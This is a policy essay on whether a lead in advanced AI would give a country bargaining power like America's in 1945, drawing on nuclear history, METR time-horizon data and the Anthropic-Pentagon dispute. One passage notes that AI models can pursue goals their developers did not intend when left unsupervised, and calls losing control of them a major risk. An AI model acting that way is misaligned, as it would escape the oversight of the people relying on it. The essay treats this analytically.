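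A Chinese negotiator could therefore sincerely cite a gap of 3 per cent while an American negotiator sincerely cited a gap of eight months. Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told China Daily that the gap was two to three months. If Chinese officials believe him and American officials believe CAISI, the two sides could fail to reach a deal in the way Fearon describes, without anyone bluffing.

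### Can a leader prove its lead?

AI is in some ways easier to inspect than the bomb was. Soviet physicists could not get an American bomb to test, but Chinese researchers can find ways to use the models that American companies release, and so get a minimum estimate of what American AI can do. Difficult results are also hard to fake. If an AI system proves a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades, anyone can check the proof. Any country can claim to have powerful AI, but a weaker country could not produce the proof, so the proof meets Fearon's test for a believable signal. It does not show how much computing power the work took, or whether the same system could plan a war well.

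A leader could also show a rival its lead through a controlled demonstration. CAISI has tested American models with some of their safeguards switched off to measure the most they can do. Testers from both countries, or from a country both trust, could do the same in secret and report only the results. The rival could supply the test problems so that the leader could not prepare for them.

In June 1945, before the bombing of Hiroshima, a group of American scientists led by the physicist James Franck proposed showing the bomb to observers from many countries in a desert or on a barren island. Oppenheimer and three other physicists advising the government replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Officials also worried that the bomb might fail in front of the audience, and they had very few bombs to spare. Even a successful demonstration can make a leader look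 weaker than a rival had feared. After the war the Americans invited foreign observers, including Soviet ones, to the tests at Bikini, where the first bomb sank only five ships out of a large target fleet and disappointed many who saw it.

The more serious difficulty is that a demonstration can help a rival catch up. Developers can train a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Anthropic has repeatedly reported large-scale attempts by Chinese laboratories to do this. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling an Anthropic model. Nobody outside the companies knows how much distillation has helped. A secret test would reveal much less than a public release, but a rival would still benefit from learning that something is possible. After Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb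 would work, which the Americans had spent years and about $2 billion finding out.

A demonstration can also help a rival defend itself. If the leader broke into a foreign military network to prove that it could, the network's owner would look for the flaw and fix it. The Modern War Institute's analysis considers whether advanced AI could find missile submarines, which countries rely on to strike back after a nuclear attack. If the leader proved it could find them, its rival would change the submarines' routes or send out underwater drones as decoys. The proof would also frighten the rival, and a government that expects to lose its submarines may feel pressure to use its weapons early.

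Keeping such a capability secret is not always more dangerous. The same analysis suggests that uncertainty about the nuclear balance could encourage arms racing and aggressive spying, but could also make a first strike less tempting because neither side could be sure it would work. It advises American officials not to make sweeping claims about AI wonder weapons, because such claims could worsen the nuclear competition.

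An AI leader could prove that it can help other countries more easily than it could prove that it can harm them. A new medicine is still useful after the leader has shown it to everyone, but a secret way into a rival's computers may stop working as soon as the rival learns of it. American leaders had less of this problem in 1945, because the bomb still worked after other countries knew about it.

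## Would a lead in AI be a lead in anything else?

Even a lead that everyone could see would give limited leverage if it covered only one technology. In 1945 the United States was ahead in almost everything a government might need, so it could offer each country something different. A country that led in AI would first have to turn its lead into goods, weapons or influence that other governments cared about.

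### Something for everyone

At the end of the war, the United States had food to export while much of Europe and Asia was hungry. It pumped about two-thirds of the world's oil and owned more than half of the world's merchant ships. Other countries received different things from it depending on what they lacked.

| Country | What it lacked | What the United States provided |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Dollars | The $3.75 billion loan of 1945 |
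| France | Dollars, coal and machinery | A $650 million credit in 1946 and relief from most of its wartime debt |
| Greece | Arms, money and ships | About $300 million in aid from 1947, and 100 cargo ships sold on credit |
| Turkey | Protection from Soviet pressure | About $100 million in mostly military aid from 1947 |
| Japan | Food, and later protection | Nearly $2 billion in aid during the occupation, then a security treaty |

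A country that had no use for one American offer often wanted another. Turkey had stayed out of nearly all the war and had no ruined cities to rebuild, but it wanted help against Soviet demands for bases on the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. The Americans also asked different countries for different things in return. France endorsed their plans for freer trade and let more Hollywood films into its cinemas, while Japan agreed to host American bases.

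Having so many advantages also limited the harm to the United States from losing any one of them. The Soviet atomic test of August 1949 ended the American nuclear monopoly, but Europe still needed dollars, the Marshall Plan continued, and no ally left NATO. The United States was rich enough to pay for a new military advantage. It roughly tripled its military spending between 1950 and 1953, largely because of the Korean War, and tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952.

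Most of these advantages came from one undamaged industrial economy, so they were less independent than they look. But a rival could not copy that economy in a few years or steal it through espionage.

An AI lead would be easier to lose than the predominance the United States had in 1945. A rival might discover a better way to train models, or steal the leader's best model. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first, and China could make the same preparations. If the United States lost its AI lead, it would still have the dollar, its navy and its allies. But China has lived with those strengths for decades without accepting American terms, so they could not replace the leverage over China that the AI lead was supposed to add.

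A new technology can also make a rival's existing assets more valuable. *National Power After AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of railways, which benefited countries rich in the materials for making steel. If advanced AI makes factories and electricity more valuable, China will benefit from having more of both than the United States, whoever builds the best models.

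### Five ways to turn AI into power

The five mechanisms that CNAS proposes differ in how much they could help a leader, and in how easily they could fail.

Economic growth and productive capacity would do most to recreate the position of 1945, since a richer country has more to give away. But companies would have to find tasks that AI does more cheaply than people, reorganise their work around AI and sell what they made before the government had more tax revenue to spend on loans, aid or arms.

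The gains could also go to other countries. An American AI system might design a better drone or battery, but a Chinese factory might be the first to make a million of them. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that China's protected home market and vast production capacity give it a scale that the United States cannot match alone. Beijing is also betting on robots. According to *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), it believes that the country that dominates AI will be the one whose systems can act in the physical world. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, expects that the countries building the best models will not necessarily gain the most from them. A country's labour market, public finances and readiness for change also matter. For example, if AI put many people out of work, they would have less money to buy what it helped to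 produce.

If people around the world relied on the leader's models for news, advice and schoolwork, its companies or government could influence what they believed. This influence would be most useful in countries with no good models of their own, and least useful in China, which keeps the main American chatbots out. It could also fail if people noticed it. Segal warns in *The AI Balance of Power* that if Washington politicises its relationship with AI companies, other countries will lose trust in American technology. Many governments already want to control more of their own AI systems.

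New military capabilities might include a cyberattack that disarms an enemy, sensors and software that find every hidden missile, or machines that plan battles better than generals do. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* says that such weapons would change war dramatically, but that powerful states would still have trouble turning military strength into the political results they want. The United States had this trouble even when it was the only country with atomic weapons.

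Armed forces also have to learn to use what engineers invent. *The Path of Most Resistance*, another essay from the research centre Perry World House, argues that AGI could bring a strategic surprise only if a country had built it into its military capabilities. In 1940 France had tanks as good as Germany's, but German crews had more radios and better training in fighting together, and Germany won in six weeks. A country with slightly worse AI could have a similar advantage if its army knew how to use it.

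Losing control of its AI systems is the most likely way for a leader to become weaker. A model can pursue goals that its developers did not intend, and the danger grows when it acts for long periods without supervision. The leader would probably suffer first if it had already handed its power grids, banks and weapons over to such systems. A government that hurries to turn its AI lead into wealth and military strength therefore increases this risk. Of America's strengths in 1945, only the bomb carried a comparable danger.

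Finally, AGI could change a country's politics. If AI made most people richer, voters might support generous offers to other countries. If it made a few people very rich and many unemployed, voters might object to sharing anything with foreigners. When Congress approved the Marshall Plan in 1948, fewer than one American worker in twenty was unemployed. CNAS recommends programmes to soften AGI's effects on society and keep countries united. China would face the same problem, and its government might handle it better or worse than America's.

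### Ding's case for diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, raise a country's power mainly by spreading through its whole economy. This takes decades, so the country that comes out ahead is often the one that adopts the technology most widely, even if another country invented it or dominates the industry that makes it.

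Ding's cases come from three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemicals, one of the most advanced industries of the time, but the United States became the leading economic power. Ding credits this to the spread of machine tools and standardised parts through many American industries. In the 1980s Japanese companies sold about half of the world's computer chips, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it did not, partly because American businesses adopted computers faster.

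Ding explains these differences mostly by education. A country needs a few brilliant researchers to make a breakthrough, but many ordinary engineers to adapt it to farms, factories and offices. America trained large numbers of mechanical engineers in the nineteenth century and of computer scientists in the twentieth.

Electricity illustrates why adoption is slow. Electric motors supplied only about 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, almost twenty years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York. Many owners began by replacing a steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts. The big gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factory around the flow of work.

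*AGI is not a milestone* makes a similar argument about AI. It points out that growth averaged less than 3 per cent a year even during the Industrial Revolution. If this pattern holds, a lead of a few months or even two years would hardly matter. A follower that started with last year's models could still overtake the leader by spreading them faster.

China seems to be attempting this. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), American companies emphasise breakthroughs, while the Chinese government emphasises diffusion through a policy called AI Plus. The policy aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027. But Ding has also argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so his theory does not simply predict that China will win.

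### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Sufficiently advanced AI might be able to redesign the workplaces that adopt it, which electric motors could not do for factories. An AI agent that uses a computer as a person does could take over an office job without anyone reorganising the office first. It could also write the software that connects new systems to old ones, which would relieve the shortage of engineers that Ding considers so important.

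In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to solve robotics and fully automate labour. The leading country's economy might then grow by tens of per cent a year, and within a decade at most its output would far exceed that of its rivals. Its lead in AI would become a lead in industry and arms, and it would have as much to offer as the United States did in 1945.

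AI would raise output much more with robots than without them, because the work that isn't sped up limits the gain, however capable the AI is. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that making a product takes 100 hours of work, 30 at a desk and 70 with physical things. If AI does the desk work ten times faster, the total falls to 73 hours, so the same workforce can make 37 per cent more. If AI and robots do 90 of the 100 hours ten times faster, the total falls to 19 hours, and output rises more than fivefold.

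*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), by the RAND economist Sytsma, has a similar implication. It models economies in which AI agents do research and compares them with economies that use AI only as a tool. In the model, economies where agents make up at least 90 per cent of the research workforce gain a growth advantage of 25 percentage points or more by 2045. Partial use of agents brings much smaller gains. The result favours Aschenbrenner if research organisations quickly hand over nearly all their research to agents, but he and Ding would disagree about how fast that will happen.

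Figures for 2026 do not yet show a great change in productivity. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year before, which is close to the average since 1947. Such figures are also hard to interpret because, as RAND explains in an analysis of how AI would appear in them, output per hour can rise when workers become more skilled, when they have more equipment, or when the economy makes better use of both. A boom in building data centres can therefore raise productivity before AI has made any office or factory more efficient.

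The American government's use of AI supports both sides. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic needed 18 months of vetting before it could support top secret projects. A faster model would not have shortened the process much, since officials were checking the company. But adoption then sped up. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic's model, Claude, received high-level security approvals for government cloud systems, and the Pentagon and the civilian government both signed agreements to use it. By early 2026 it was supporting American military operations in Iran, according to Segal.

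Ding's argument fits the evidence so far better than Aschenbrenner's does. But most of that evidence concerns AI that does computer work, while Aschenbrenner's prediction depends on AI that can also build and run machines. Laws, safety tests and the time needed to build factories would slow the spread of even that kind of AI, though it would probably still spread faster than electricity did. Until such AI arrives, an AI leader could offer a much narrower range of things than the United States could in 1945. It could offer software, research and access to computing, but a country short of fuel or ships would still have to get them from someone else.

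### Who owns the lead?

In 1945 the American government owned the atomic bombs, and it could lend dollars once Congress agreed. Private companies did much of the work on the bombs, but on the government's terms. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant in Washington state for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 then gave the government ownership of nearly all the country's facilities for producing bomb material.

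The American government directly controlled the loans and weapons that mattered most in the negotiations after the war, but it did not own everything that made the country powerful. American oil companies, for example, held the rights to Saudi Arabia's oil, and the government tried and failed to buy into their concession in 1943.

Private companies own the most advanced AI models. Segal reports that the American government spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper, calls it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budgets of nearly every country. The companies also understand their models better than officials do.

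*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. A company's chief executive can decide to release a model that other people might use to harm millions. The comparison is loose, because the harm would be indirect and a board or a government might intervene, but in both cases one person's decision could have enormous consequences.

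### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how much control the government has over a leading AI company. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn it demanded a new contract permitting "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law did not deal with the surveillance AI makes possible.

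On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

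The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after installation, but by the time of the ruling nobody disputed that the company lacked the access to do so. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

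On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's other designation. The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform some military tasks (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

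Both rulings remain in effect, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems even though the California court struck down the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still going on in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

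The government and Anthropic have kept working together despite this. By August the government was discussing the use of Anthropic's Mythos model in several sensitive areas, and the company signed the White House Accord four days after losing its appeal.

The Pentagon had a reasonable concern. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that an army cannot plan properly if an essential supplier controls lawful military uses of its product. Anthropic also had a reasonable concern, since it knew more than the Pentagon about where its model was likely to fail. The dispute did not settle who should decide in such cases.

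### What private ownership does to bargaining

A government can block a company's exports more easily than it can make the company supply something. In June 2026 the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models with a single order. Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms but did not do it. If the American government had trouble getting a company to serve the American armed forces, it might have more trouble getting one to serve a foreign government as part of a deal.

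The U.S. government could pay companies to take part, as it paid American farmers and manufacturers for much of what it sent abroad under the Marshall Plan. But if it offered to share advanced AI, the company supplying the model would have to keep running it, updating it and preventing misuse for years, and might set conditions of its own.

Promises to hold back would be harder still, because every leading company would have to keep them, including any that thought them foolish. Congress could require this by law, but until it did, Chinese officials would have to judge the intentions of several companies as well as the president's.

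Private ownership also means that a country relying on American AI could lose access through a dispute with either Washington or the company that supplies it. Segal points out that AI companies could cut weaker countries off from models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or regulation. In 1945, by contrast, Britain had to deal only with the American government for its loan.

China's government may find it easier to direct its companies. Segal describes its policy of military-civil fusion, which speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI to the armed forces. Chinese companies still have their own commercial interests, but they are much less likely to sue the defence ministry.

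How much a company can resist the government depends partly on its lead over competitors. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. But according to the Clearinghouse, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months while it switched suppliers. If one company had a model that no other could match, the government would have to accept the company's terms, take control of it, or do without the model that gave the country its lead.

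## How much time would there be to negotiate?

An AI leader might have only months to negotiate, because its advantage could shrink during the talks. The United States had more time in the 1940s, because other countries needed American money and goods for longer than it took to negotiate with them.

### How long the advantages and the negotiations lasted

The American atomic monopoly lasted four years and six weeks, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. American economic superiority lasted much longer. The United States exchanged foreign governments' dollars for gold until August 1971, and it still had the world's largest economy at the end of the century.

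Two of the main agreements of the 1940s and two later arms-control treaties each took one to five years to go from a first full draft to entry into force.

| Agreement | First full draft | Text settled | In force | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bretton Woods | September 1941 | July 1944 | December 1945 | About 4¼ years |
| United Nations Charter | Summer 1943 | June 1945 | October 1945 | About 2¼ years |
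| Limited Test Ban Treaty | August 1962 | July 1963 | October 1963 | Just over 1 year |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | June 1968 | March 1970 | About 4½ years |

The totals depend on what counts as a first draft. The test ban looks quick because the count starts with a text the United States and Britain proposed in August 1962, but talks on a ban had begun in Geneva in 1958. The count for the UN Charter starts with drafts State Department staff wrote a year before the Dumbarton Oaks talks.

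Negotiating Bretton Woods took slightly longer than the whole American atomic monopoly lasted. The delay did the United States little harm, since its allies needed dollars even more when the talks ended than when they began. There was less time for the talks on atomic energy. Zaidi and Dafoe note that secrecy had kept most of Washington from thinking seriously about international control before Hiroshima. Baruch presented the American plan eleven months into the monopoly, and by the time the UN commission voted on it, more than a third of the monopoly was over.

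### How long Americans expected the monopoly to last

Nobody in 1945 knew how much time there was. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, finds guesses ranging from two years to never. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, gave three different estimates in three months.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time until another country had the bomb |
|---|---|---|
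| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, science advisers | September 1944 | Within 4 years |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years |
| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, probably 20 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years |
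| Central Intelligence Agency | September 1948 | Probably by mid-1953 |

Groves knew more secrets than the physicists, but his forecasts were worse. He knew that the Americans and their partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. He was right that uranium and industry would be the Soviet project's biggest obstacles. But he did not account for Stalin's ability to take resources from a hungry population, or to strip factories from Eastern Europe. He also seems to have ignored Soviet espionage, although he knew more about it than other forecasters. The physicists came closer partly by luck, because they paid less attention to uranium and industry.

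The forecasters also meant different things by "having a bomb", with some thinking of the basic science and others of a first test or a stockpile. "Five years" was a popular answer in 1945, and people were still giving it in 1948. Gordin thinks forecasts of AGI have the same weakness, and that it is worse because nobody knows exactly what AGI will look like.

These mistakes affected policy. Zaidi and Dafoe write that American officials worried too little about an arms race because they expected to stay ahead, and few looked more than about ten years into the future. The diplomat George Kennan and others thought diplomacy, or even a Soviet collapse, might stop the Soviet project before it succeeded. In 1947 James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, called the years before any rival could attack with weapons of mass destruction "our years of opportunity".

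American officials' confidence made them slower to compromise but also slower to consider a preventive war, so their error may have made the late 1940s safer. If they had believed Bush and Conant, they might have offered Moscow better terms, or listened more closely to the generals who wanted to attack.

### What an expiring lead does to both sides

A leader that expects to lose its advantage should try to settle early, while its rival should try to wait. An example with invented numbers shows how much the leader can lose by waiting. As before, the two sides have 100 units to share, and each side gets its fallback plus half of the gain from an agreement. The leader's fallback is 50. The rival's is 10 this year but will be 35 next year, when its technology has improved.

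A split based only on this year's fallbacks would give the leader 70 and the rival 30, but the rival can get 42.5 by waiting until next year. Suppose the rival would lose 5 units from a year without an agreement. It will then reject anything less than 37.5 now, which leaves the leader at most 62.5. The leader is far stronger this year than it will be next year, but agreeing now gets it at most 5 units more than the 57.5 it could get by waiting, and all 5 come from the loss the rival avoids by not waiting.

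Britain and the Soviet Union behaved so differently in 1945 partly because only Britain needed an agreement quickly. It was running out of dollars, while Stalin had a bomb project under way and each month of stalled talks brought him closer to a bomb.

The leader might also be tempted to attack before it loses its advantage. Suppose that it would win a war with a probability of 0.8 this year and 0.5 next year, that the winner takes a prize worth 1, and that each side loses 0.1 by fighting. The leader can expect 0.7 from a war now. Next year the rival would give up at most 0.6 to avoid one. It could promise more now, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise. The leader therefore does better by attacking, unless the rival can hand over enough immediately to make up the difference. Fearon and Powell both treat this kind of commitment problem as a cause of war.

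In the example, the leader is tempted to attack because its chance of winning falls by 0.3, more than the two sides' combined losses from war of 0.2. A nuclear war would be so destructive that this condition would rarely hold between the United States and China. Secret sabotage does much less damage, so a leader that expected to be overtaken might try that instead.

### What a lead of nine months means

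The research organisation METR measures AI progress by time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task that a model should complete with a given reliability, usually half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task much faster. To estimate a horizon, METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks, fits a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

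Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

Dividing a lead in months by the doubling time of 3.6 months gives the number of doublings between the leader's time horizon and its rival's. A nine-month lead, the highest recent figure for how far Chinese models might fall behind, is 2.5 doublings, so the leader's horizon would be about 5.7 times as long as its rival's. A four-month lead is 1.1 doublings, which would make it about 2.2 times as long. If the leader's horizon were 27 hours, a rival nine months behind would have a horizon of just under five hours, and a rival four months behind would have one of about twelve and a half hours.

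The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, while one kind of systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the 3.6-month figure is off by up to 10 per cent, the ratio for a nine-month lead is between 4.8 and 6.9.

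Even an exact ratio would not mean that the leader was 5.7 times as powerful. METR's tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. They have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, while most jobs have vaguer instructions and results that are harder to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's tests with figures from OpenAI and Google on their own use of AI. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

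Equal ratios do not represent equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The AI systems found tasks that take people 30 minutes only slightly harder than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Moving from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

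A lead in technology can also stop mattering once the rival has enough of it. Looking ten years ahead, Oppenheimer wrote in *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) that it was "small comfort that the Soviet Union is four years behind us". A country that can already destroy its enemy's cities gains little from having more bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe see no such obvious limit to the strategic value of AI. If they are right, a lead in AI could stay useful for longer than a lead in bombs did.

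A nine-month lead means that the rival will have something like today's best American model nine months from now. The Americans may have a better one by then, so the lead could last longer than nine months. The atomic monopoly ended on a particular day because a first bomb changed what the Soviet Union could do. With AI, the comparable date would be when the rival's systems became good enough for some decisive purpose, such as defending its military networks against the leader's best attacks. If the leader had reached that level nine months earlier, it would have had nine months to use the advantage.

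### If AI progress speeds up

Each month of a lead is worth more when progress is faster, and there is some evidence that progress has already sped up. METR examined work at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main finding: progress was about twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders cannot fully check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, that evidence could help other developers.

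Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster, even without a runaway acceleration. If time horizons grew that much faster, it would greatly change what a lead is worth.

| Lead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Twice as fast | Three times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 4.7 times | 10 times |
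| 9 months | 5.7 times | 32 times | 181 times |

The table assumes that the rival stays the same number of months behind, and nobody knows whether the trend will continue that far. But a four-month lead at double speed would be nearly as large, on this measure, as a nine-month lead is now. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict automated research could compress many years of progress into months. A lead of a few months might then be worth more than the whole atomic monopoly was, while leaving even less time to negotiate.

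AI systems would also keep improving quickly while governments negotiated. The test ban took just over thirteen months from draft to entry into force. At the present rate, time horizons would grow about thirteenfold over the same period, so a limit that seemed strict in the first draft might be obsolete when it took effect.

### Could governments agree faster?

Governments could save time by settling the text before they need it, as they did for the Bretton Woods conference, which took only three weeks. But Congress did not approve the agreement until a year later, and it took effect five months after that. The Senate approved the UN Charter much faster, by 89 votes to 2 about a month after the signing, partly because Roosevelt had put senators from both parties in the American delegation. A country leading in AI could prepare its legislature in the same way.

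Zaidi and Dafoe think Byrnes could have worked harder to win over Congress before taking his proposal on the atomic bomb to Moscow in December 1945. Truman then chose Baruch as negotiator largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him, and Baruch made the American plan harsher. The need for approval at home therefore affected the terms as well as the timing.

Unrelated events can hold up a finished treaty too. The Senate put off its vote on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, and did not approve the treaty until the following March. A president can avoid the Senate by making an executive agreement, but the next president can abandon that more easily than a treaty. China's government would probably have less trouble getting an agreement approved, since its legislature does not oppose the Communist Party's leaders.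 Most of the delay would therefore probably be on the American side.

AI could help negotiators by drafting texts, finding loopholes and suggesting trades, but drafting was seldom the slow part of negotiating. Acheson's committee produced its detailed plan for atomic energy in about two months, and the talks based on it still failed.

AI might help more with verification. In 1946 any inspection thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would have shown them where to bomb. An AI inspector could examine a data centre's records and tell the other government only whether the centre had broken an agreed limit. But the inspected country would worry that the system might leak secrets, and the other country would worry that someone had tampered with the system's reports. Both would want their own experts to test it first, which would take time. For comparison, the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave its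 first members up to two years after it took effect to bring their inspection agreements into force.

AI would also speed up the research that the negotiators were trying to limit. If it halved the time needed for talks but doubled the pace of progress, the leading country's models would change as much during the talks as they would have without AI. Governments could keep up by letting AI systems negotiate for them, but they would have to trust those systems a great deal, even if they did not trust each other's promises.

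Crises sometimes produce much quicker agreements. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962 after thirteen days. Khrushchev agreed to withdraw his missiles, while Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. No legislature had to vote on the deal. Cuba refused to let inspectors in, but Americans could watch from planes and ships as the missiles left.

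The following July, negotiators in Moscow finished the test ban treaty in eleven days, and the Senate approved it two months later. They could move quickly because the treaty left out underground tests. A treaty that banned those too was not ready to sign until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

These cases suggest that a leader with nine months could get a modest agreement, especially one that each side could check for itself. The leader could not count on getting inspectors into its rival's data centres in that time, even after a serious scare.

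A scare can also make governments rush to build weapons instead of negotiating. In January 1950, five months after the first Soviet atomic test, Truman announced that the United States would work on a hydrogen bomb.

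## Could an AI lead widen instead of wearing away?

American predominance shrank as other countries recovered. Japan's output per person rose from about a fifth of America's in 1950 to about two-thirds in 1973, and the United States lost more than half of its gold reserves between 1949 and 1971. Countries that are behind can grow quickly by adopting technology that others have already paid to develop. After the war, American companies often sold them this technology. In the early 1950s, for example, the small Japanese company that later became Sony bought a licence from the American manufacturer Western Electric to make transistors.

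Some researchers think advanced AI could let the leading country pull further ahead each year instead of losing its lead. Its government could then expect better terms the longer it waited.

### Growth that speeds up

Tom Davidson makes the economic case for a widening lead in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which he calls speculative. The essay leaves out how other countries might respond with force.

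Davidson's main argument is that AGI and capable robots would make the growth rate keep rising, a pattern called superexponential growth. Countries have recently doubled their output about every 30 years. They can build more factories, but they cannot manufacture more workers. With AGI and capable robots, they could in effect do so by spending their output on machines that do any kind of work. The added labour would produce more output, which would pay for still more labour. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

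A simple formula shows why this would favour the leader. Suppose a country's output in year t is 1/(T − t), where T is 10 for the leader and 11 for the follower. The follower is always one year behind.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 10.00 | 0.91 | 11 |

In this example, the follower goes through the same stages as the leader a year later, but a year matters far more when output is growing explosively. With steady exponential growth, the ratio of the two countries' outputs would never change. If both grew by 3 per cent a year, or by 30 per cent, a leader that started 1.1 times as large would stay 1.1 times as large.

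The formula gives infinite output in year 10, so growth would have to slow before then. Energy, materials or the need to get rid of waste heat would eventually limit it. Suppose output cannot rise above 10. The leader reaches this limit in year 9.9 and stops growing, and the follower reaches it a year later. The leader is more than twice as large as the follower only from year 9 to year 10.8. Unless the leader uses that time to make its advantage permanent, the two end up equal.

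### Trade and copying

Countries that trade with each other grow partly as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if every country had the same AI, the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or trading bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

The United States might reach that share by leading in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. Multiplying American output, now about a quarter of the world's, by eight relative to everyone else's gives roughly that figure. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

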